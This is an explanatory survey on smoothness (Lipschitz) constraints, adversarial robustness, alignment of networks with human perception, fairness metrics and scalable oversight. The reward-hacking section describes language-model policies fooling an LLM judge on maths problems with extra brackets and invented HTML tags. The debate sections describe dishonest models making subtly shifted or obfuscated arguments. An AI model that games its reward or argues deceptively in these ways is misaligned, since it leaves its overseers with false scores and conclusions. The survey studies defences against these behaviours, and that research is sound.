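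The usual limit of 8/255 on changes to CIFAR-10 images may be too large for some images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* includes a small human study of images that AutoAttack had changed within this limit to fool the paper's best network. It estimates that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, which puts human accuracy near 90%. The network's accuracy under attack was 74%, so more than a third of its apparent errors may be on images that people would also label differently.

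Certified radii for photographs are much smaller. LipNeXt certifies an l2 radius of 1 for some ImageNet images, which is about a twentieth of the change that replaced the goldfinch. Invariance adversarial examples should be rare at such radii. The usual weakness of these certificates is that they cover too small a range of changes.

### Changes that affect both people and robust models

Robust networks are also sensitive to some of the same image changes as people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) changed photographs to mislead either an ordinary ResNet-50 or an adversarially trained one, then showed them to 119 people. The participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories.

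The changes had an l2 length of up to 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of length 30 hardly affects people's answers. Changes designed to fool the ordinary network also had little effect, but when the changes were designed to fool the robust network, about 90% of answers differed from the original category.

Image changes made using the robust network could also steer people towards a chosen category. People picked the target 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, up to the same limit, had almost no effect. The results were similar for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so they were not due to rushed viewing.

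Robust networks are much closer to people than ordinary networks are in which image changes sway them, although people needed changes about twice as large for the same effect. But a change of length 30 is ten times the limit used in the network's training and amounts to about 20 brightness steps for every colour value in the image. Many of the changed pictures look to people like the new category, so neither the network nor the people are clearly wrong.

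Gaziv and colleagues started from changes that affect a robust network and found that these also matter to people. This is compatible with the result of Tramèr and colleagues because they searched in the opposite direction, starting from changes that matter to people and finding many that did not affect robust networks.

### Where networks and people look

Another comparison uses saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output, as measured by the absolute value of the output's gradient with respect to that pixel. Ordinary networks tend to give noisy maps that contain little information about the object in the picture.

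Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. For two classes, the loss pushes the classes' average scores apart and uses a hinge term to penalise examples whose margin is too small. They prove that if the classes are separated and the margin setting is small enough, the gradient of the optimal function f at an input x has length 1 and leads straight to the nearest decision boundary, at distance |f(x)|. The gradient also points towards an example of the other class that the transport plan pairs with x. The easiest way to fool such a network is therefore to make the image more like a member of the other class. On MNIST, following the gradient turned a 0 into a recognisable 5.

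The comparison of these maps with human judgement used ClickMe, a dataset that records which parts of about 200,000 ImageNet photographs people consider important for recognition. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of maps, divided by the agreement between people. The 1-Lipschitz networks scored higher than more than 100 other networks, including a ResNet-50 trained to match human maps. The 1-Lipschitz networks' accuracy on ImageNet was 67%, or 70% with twice as many parameters, compared with 75% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

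The constraint may not be the only cause, because the networks also differ in their loss. Researchers cannot simply train an ordinary network with the same loss, because a network that classifies the training data correctly could lower it indefinitely by scaling up its scores. The comparison also covers only which parts of a picture networks and people use. A network can use the same part as a person and still label the picture differently.

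### Inputs that only a network recognises

The studies so far start from real images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli instead consider the set of all possible inputs that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90%, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for the class. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passes 90%.

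They measure the size of the set by its effective dimension,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their main directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the result is 10. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over classes.

| Images | Effective dimension | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural images of a class | about 10 | 3,072 |
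| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet, natural images of a class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they conclude that networks recognise exponentially more images as cats than people do. They attribute adversarial examples to this, because if the "cat" set fills nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog is close to it. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions. The samples usually looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced a few recognisable animals, in classes with unusually low dimensions. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, these were a horse, a dog and a deer, with dimensions of 140, 133 and 80.

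The sampling method probably produces part of this correlation, because the measured dimension partly reflects how hard the network is to fool. The search stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny step, so its samples are almost unchanged random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. The search must go much further for a robust network, and the samples come to share features of the class.

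The comparison with people is also indirect, because no one rated any images. Natural photographs stand in for everything that people would recognise, but people also recognise drawings and badly distorted pictures of cats, so the human figure should be higher than 10. Still, hardly anyone would see a cat in the noise images, but even the most robust networks confidently classify many of them as objects. A Lipschitz bound alone doesn't prevent this, since it allows high confidence far from the training data.

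### Images on which robust models disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained for l-infinity changes of 4/255, and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier might label an image a lion and the other a race car. The search varied the input to an image generator, so the results contained object-like forms instead of noise.

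The final set had 1,008 images from all six pairs of classifiers and eight categories. Sixty people each chose between the two labels for 168 images and stated how confident they were, which gave ten answers per image.

| Prediction from | Agreement with a person's answer |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images designed to split them from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other people who saw the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
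| 17 other robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other person, on all images | average 81.3% |

The average agreement in the first row has to be about 50%, however good the classifiers are, because the two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers and each person's answer matches exactly one of them. The individual scores are more informative, and none of the four was much higher than the rest. According to simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier would have scored about 86% if people's judgements had followed it. Ambiguous pictures don't explain the result, because agreement was still close to 50% on images that all ten people labelled the same way.

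The 17 other classifiers provide a fairer test because the search did not target them. They agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other. Neither their clean accuracy nor their accuracy under attack was significantly related to how often they agreed with people.

The study tested only adversarially trained classifiers, with no ordinary networks for comparison, so it does not show that robust training is useless for this purpose. In a 2020 experiment by Golan and co-workers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. The study's results also may not carry over to 1-Lipschitz networks, which it did not test.

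These findings are consistent with those of Gaziv and colleagues if robust training shapes only part of a network's behaviour. It controls the network's answers within a small distance of the training photographs, but the images in this test can lie far outside that range, where the training objective does not specify the boundary between a lion and a race car.

### Fitting latent space to human judgements

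Human judgements can supply some of this missing information. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) adjusts a network's latent space so that its distances match the similarities people see. Before this adjustment, one standard vision transformer placed lizards near plants and fruit, presumably because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

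The method, AligNet, has three steps:

1. Take a large vision model and transform its latent space to fit human answers to the question of which of three pictures is the odd one out. The transformed model, called the teacher, predicted 61.7% of new answers. Because people disagree, the best possible score was about 66.7%.
2. Group ImageNet pictures by their positions in the teacher's latent space, draw sets of three from these groups, and let the teacher assign a probability to each picture being the odd one out.
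3. Train other networks until the distances in their own latent spaces give the same probabilities.

The second step produces as many training examples as needed from a small amount of human data.

The networks' agreement with the majority human answer rose most on pictures from broadly different categories, from 36–57% before training to 66–69% after. Their uncertainty also matched people's more closely. On these pictures, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

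The adjusted networks were more robust on two kinds of test. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that networks often misclassify. It also rose on tests where the training and test pictures come from different subgroups of a class. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not report testing these networks against attacks that make small, deliberate changes to images, and nothing in the method limits the Lipschitz constant.

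A latent space fitted to human judgement can still be fragile. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim, an image-similarity measure tuned to human choices. Changes invisible to people moved a picture as far in DreamSim's latent space as replacing it with a picture of something else.

LipSim combines the two approaches. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network f to imitate DreamSim, then tuned it on human answers to the question of which of two pictures, x₀ or x₁, is more like a reference picture x. All latent codes have length 1, and the distance between two pictures is 1 minus the dot product of their codes. The difference between the two distances from x is then

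f(x)·(f(x₁) − f(x₀)).

If an attacker changes x by δ, f(x) moves by at most ‖δ‖, so this difference changes by at most ‖δ‖·‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖. The network's choice therefore cannot change within a radius equal to the size of the difference divided by ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖. With a difference of 0.1 and codes 0.5 apart, the radius is 0.2. The general formula for certified radii gives only 0.05.

LipSim's output reflects human judgement and has a robustness certificate, but the certificate still measures the attacker's change in pixel values. A large enough radius would again include changes that people notice but the network must ignore.

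## Smoothness and human values

People find it easier to say which of two pictures looks more like a third than to write down what they want from a system that gives advice, grants loans or acts on its own. Training usually relies on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. A smoothness constraint limits how fast this score changes but does not determine what it rewards.

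### A smooth reward can be wrong

Suppose readers want 200-word answers, and an answer's true value falls by 1 for every 100 words above or below that length. The proxy reward rises by 0.1 for every extra 100 words.

| Length of answer | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 0 | 0 |
| 300 words | −1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 words | −8 | 0.8 |

The proxy is ten times smoother than the true value and matches it exactly at 200 words, but a model that maximises the proxy will write as much as it can. Even a goal and its opposite are equally smooth, because multiplying a function by −1 leaves its Lipschitz constant unchanged.

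Smoothness limits how fast the error grows with distance from a case that someone has checked. If the proxy has a Lipschitz constant of K, the true value has a constant of L, and the two agree at one point, they differ by at most (K + L)d at distance d. Here K + L is 1.1 per 100 words, so the limit at 1,000 words is 8.8, which equals the gap in the table.

### Fairness as a Lipschitz condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, use smoothness to define fair treatment. They start from the principle that people who are similar for the purposes of a decision should be treated similarly. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people, from 0 for interchangeable to 1 for entirely different, and let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x. A classifier is fair if

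D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people, where D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. For a loan, D can be the difference in the chance of approval, so two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

The outcomes have to be partly random, because a lender with a strict cut-off accepts one of two nearly identical applicants and rejects the other. This is the same jump that stops a classifier's labels from being Lipschitz. The lender can still pursue its own interests within the constraint. Finding the fair classifier that best serves them is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

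The value judgement is in the metric d. Suppose two applicants have the same income and repayment record but live in different neighbourhoods. If the metric excludes neighbourhood, the distance between them is 0 and the lender must give them the same chance of a loan. If living in different neighbourhoods puts them at distance 1, the lender may accept one and reject the other. The lender satisfies the same Lipschitz condition in both cases. Dwork and colleagues therefore want the metric to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it.

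Even a reasonable metric can leave room for discrimination. In one published example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and the metric splits everyone into two distant groups, roughly by credit score. The low-score group contains 90% of the minority but only 10% of everyone else. A hostile lender can show this whole group an offensive advertisement, which treats similar people alike but drives away most of the minority and only a small share of everyone else.

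Dwork and colleagues also calculate how large such a gap can be. The largest possible difference in the two populations' average treatment equals the earthmover distance between them, which is the smallest average distance the members of one population would have to move to be spread out like the other. If people with similar scores are at distance 0 and the two score groups are at distance 1, 80% of the minority would have to move a distance of 1. The chance of seeing the advertisement can therefore differ by 80 percentage points, as it does in the example.

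A tighter Lipschitz limit would be a poor remedy, since the tightest limit treats everybody identically. One alternative requires the two populations to receive the same treatment on average, but relaxes the Lipschitz condition between people from different populations. Another changes the metric so that the strongest members of the minority count as similar to the strongest members of the majority. The reasoning is that unequal access to resources may have left some people's potential undeveloped, and the original metric does not measure that potential.

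### Learning and certifying a fairness metric

Someone still has to supply the metric. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that people who are similar in one context may not be similar in another, so one metric will not suit every decision. Dwork and colleagues suggest asking an expert panel about selected pairs of people, and *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes Ilvento's proposal to use a human arbiter.

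Knowing how similar some pairs of people are does not determine how similar other pairs are. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) allows a small violation τ of the Lipschitz condition, but notes that a sample of pairs cannot guarantee even this weaker condition for all pairs. The classifier might treat two interchangeable people differently if nobody was asked to compare them.

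A fairness metric does not determine the decisions. For example, two advertisers can use the same measure of creditworthiness, one to reach people with good credit and the other to reach people with poor credit. A fairness metric is therefore less demanding than the distance that Tramèr and colleagues proved to be as hard to find as a perfect classifier.

For photographs, comparing pixels is a poor way to decide whether two people are similar. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, use the latent space of a generative model instead. Their method, LASSI, certifies that a classifier ignores an attribute such as skin tone:

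1. An invertible generative model turns a photograph into a latent code z.
2. The average code of photographs labelled "pale skin", minus the average code of the others, gives a direction a.
3. All codes z + t·a with |t| ≤ ε count as similar people. They form a straight line in latent space but a complicated curve in pixel space.
4. A second network learns to map the whole line to nearly the same representation. A form of randomised smoothing then gives a distance c from the original's representation that no point on the line exceeds.
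5. Ordinary randomised smoothing gives the final classifier a certified radius r around that representation. If c is smaller than r, everyone on the line gets the same label, with high probability.

LASSI was tested on 312 photographs of celebrities, with a classifier that predicted whether the person was smiling. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Attribute to ignore | Ordinary training, accuracy | Ordinary training, certified fair | LASSI, accuracy | LASSI, certified fair |
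|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 86.3 | 0.6 | 85.9 | 98.0 |
| Youth | 86.3 | 38.2 | 86.3 | 98.8 |
| Heavy make-up | 86.3 | 0.4 | 85.6 | 91.3 |
| Pale skin, youth and blond hair | 86.2 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

The constraint barely reduces accuracy here, presumably because none of these attributes matters much for recognising a smile. The certified shares are only lower bounds, so the ordinary classifier may be less unfair than the table suggests.

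The result also depends on the definition of similarity. When Peychev and colleagues calculated the skin-tone direction with a different method and changed the length of the line to match, the certified share for ordinary training rose from 0.6% to 34.0%. Ordinary training does not use the direction, so the change probably reflects the definition more than the classifier. They also point out that the line may leave out people whom an observer would consider similar, and that treating similar individuals alike does not guarantee fairness between groups.

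### Sharp rewards and reward hacking

Developers train language models with proxy rewards, which can come from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, a fixed rule that checks answers, or another language model acting as a judge. The language model in training, called the policy, may learn to exploit errors in the proxy, which is known as reward hacking. The usual defence is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of the initial model. The penalty keeps the policy near responses that the proxy is likely to score accurately, but also limits how much the policy can learn.

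Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead penalise the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters, not its inputs. Their argument has three steps:

1. The penalty steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely lower the reward.
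2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward is Lipschitz, similar responses have similar true rewards. A pair of similar responses with very different proxy rewards therefore reveals an error in the proxy.

The third step has an exact form. Suppose that people prefer the first of two responses with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Let the true reward have Lipschitz constant L, and let P be the share of pairs that lie within a distance δ of each other but have proxy rewards more than K apart. If K is greater than Lδ, the proxy's loss in predicting people's choices exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

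2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²·P.

With L = 1, δ = 0.1 and K = 2, people would choose the better response in such a pair at most 52.5% of the time, while the proxy predicts at least 88%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.025.

The inequality shows that a sharp proxy is wrong, but a flat proxy can also be wrong. For example, the proxy that rewards long answers produces no sharp pairs, so P is zero and the inequality does not detect its error. The second step also assumes that responses vary continuously, with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model's responses are sequences of discrete tokens. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

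Each training update works as follows:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters.
2. Move the parameters by εg, with ε = 0.001, and compute the gradient g′ there using the same responses.
3. Return to the original parameters and update them with g + γ(g′ − g)/ε, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The added term approximates the gradient of ½‖g‖². In one set of experiments, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

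To test whether flatness goes with accuracy, Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the true reward. In one run, the gradient, the sharpness of the maximum and the proxy's error fell together after the reward had levelled off. The timing could be a coincidence, but stronger gradient penalties also gave lower errors in another experiment that varied their strength directly. The strongest penalty brought the error below its initial value.

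The penalty also improved responses to general instructions. For a three-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the policy's response over a reference response 59.2% of the time with this penalty, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with no penalty. GPT-4.1-Nano had also supplied the preferences used to train the proxy, so the comparison did not test the responses against human judgement.

The clearest case of reward hacking came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language model judge with 1.5 billion parameters scored each answer from 1 to 5 and had access to the correct solution. The table shows the policy's actual accuracy in percent.

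| Training | 0.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, rule | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the larger policy became far worse at mathematics after training with the judge. Policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. For the smaller policy, the gradient grew as the hacking began, as the theory predicts. The gradient penalty gave the best result in every column, but the comparison with the KL penalty is not entirely even, because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for these problems and the KL runs used a lower learning rate. Only the smaller policy's figures are averages over several runs.

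The main theoretical difficulty with requiring a reward to be smooth is choosing how to measure the distance between responses. One suggestion is to measure it in a latent space that reflects meaning, but a true reward for mathematics may not be smooth in any natural distance. For example, changing "12" to "13" is a tiny edit that can make a correct answer wrong.

They also warn that the penalty might favour maxima that are flat but wrong. It could then cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would give false reassurance. They did not observe this, but their tests do not rule it out for other proxies.

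### Why a proof about debate needs a Lipschitz condition

People cannot check every step of a long piece of work by an AI system. One proposed solution is debate, in which two models argue over an answer and people judge only a small part of the argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that debate can work under certain conditions, including a Lipschitz condition.

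One example is a review of research on caffeine and learning, which requires many judgements, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. For each judgement, the first model estimates the probability that a person would say yes. The second model may challenge one of these estimates. People then answer that question many times, and the first model loses if the share of yes answers is too far from its estimate.

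A dishonest model could shift every probability by an amount too small for this test to detect. In a review with T steps, errors of about 1/T each can add up and change the conclusion. The proof therefore assumes that the review procedure is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no answer's probability changes by more than ε, the probability of a positive conclusion changes by less than Kε. This constrains only the procedure that combines people's judgements, so people may still give opposite answers to two nearly identical questions.

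Some procedures are much more sensitive than others. Suppose a positive conclusion requires a yes to all 1,000 independent questions. If each yes has a probability of 99.99%, the conclusion is positive 90% of the time. Lowering each probability to 99.9% reduces this to 37%, so K is at least several hundred. If a positive conclusion requires only a majority of yeses, and each yes has a probability of 90%, K is below 3.

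The number of human answers the proof requires grows with K², so debate takes less effort than checking all T steps only if K is well below √T, which is 100 for a review with 10,000 steps. The proof is about growth rates and is not a practical recipe, because with the constants in the published protocol, checking a single challenged step takes millions of human answers even for K = 1.

In the proof, people's judgements are the standard of truth, and the Lipschitz condition does not make those judgements correct. If most people would overlook a flaw, the honest model's task is therefore to report that they would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people answer some questions wrongly.

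A later protocol addresses a different weakness, obfuscated arguments. For example, a dishonest model may argue that a large number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains an actual factor. A quick test can show both models that the number is not prime, but neither can find a factor, so the honest model cannot say which claim is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the second model assign a probability to each claim instead. To win, the first model has to identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

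This protocol relies on a similar condition, called ρ-stability, which requires that if each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose that two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority requires reversing a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter is picked at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being reversed and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4.

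Without stability, the second model can still defeat false arguments, but it may also defeat correct ones. Stability is therefore necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Even with stability, the guaranteed reward for a correct argument with d levels of supporting claims is small. It is 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/4,096 with ρ = 4 and d = 5, although the final round alone can be worth up to 1. The definition of stability also has to be exact. An earlier version used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem.

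### Can training remove the squiggles?

A model trained to classify actions as good or bad may be right in almost every ordinary case and still fail in the cases that a powerful search finds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 about how easily training can remove such errors. Davis (2024) quotes their exchange in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

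Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to produce "weird squiggles", irregularities of the kind that adversarial examples expose. Inputs that exploit these squiggles look typical of the training data, but the network labels them in ways people did not intend. He doubted that, by the time people tried to build human-level AI, anyone would have a competitive training method that avoided squiggles a powerful intelligence could find. He also thought no feasible amount of extra computation would remove them.

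Christiano replied that classifying every small variation of an image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

A low Lipschitz constant would make squiggles wider but would not remove them. If the learned function and the intended one both have a constant of 1 and differ by 1 at some input, they differ by at least 0.5 everywhere within a distance of 0.25 from that input. Random tests are more likely to hit a wide error than a narrow spike. But if each input consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, a region of that radius fills only about two millionths of the space, and the share shrinks rapidly as dimensions are added.

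Davis describes an experiment by Gilmer and co-workers in which a network was almost always right but still made such errors. The network had to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on ten million new ones. But its decision boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so it misclassified some points on the spheres.

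On balance, Davis thinks the evidence since 2018 somewhat supports Christiano. An attack on an adversarially trained digit classifier had to make changes that people would recognise, such as erasing part of a 9's loop so that it looks like a 4 or a 7. Davis gives most weight to Gaziv and colleagues' finding that changes designed to fool robust networks also sway people. Davis is not an expert and presents this as a clue rather than a settled answer.

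The evidence supports Christiano's prediction better than it answers Yudkowsky's worry, because the prediction concerned variations of natural images, and a powerful search is not limited to those. Reznik and colleagues searched more widely and found many images on which robust classifiers confidently disagreed. Even for small changes to CIFAR-10 images, the forecast by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that closing the remaining gap through computation alone is impractical.

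Commenters on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* question whether the lesson from images applies to human values. One doubts that the boundaries people care about are smooth, because a tiny change to a business plan can lead to a small change in behaviour and then a huge change in profit. Another answers that a boundary can be learnable without being smooth, and that the problem is how badly standard methods approximate it on artificial inputs. If the first commenter is right about business plans, a strict Lipschitz limit would force errors near the boundary, however good the training data is.

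Another reply mentions KataGo, a Go program trained mainly by playing against itself. It faced an opponent throughout training but is still vulnerable to adversarial attacks, possibly because a copy of the program rarely tries the strange moves an attacker would use.

The most serious objection is that adversarial training requires a known set of attacks and a true label for each attacked input. For photographs, developers allow changes up to a fixed size and assume that the label stays the same. It is not obvious how to do either when the "attacker" is a superintelligence searching for actions that score well, because it can change almost anything about the world, and a small change may matter a great deal. Developers could ask people to judge each new situation instead, but that would be slow and expensive. People might also misjudge some situations, since the images made by Gaziv and colleagues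 show that human perception has weaknesses too.
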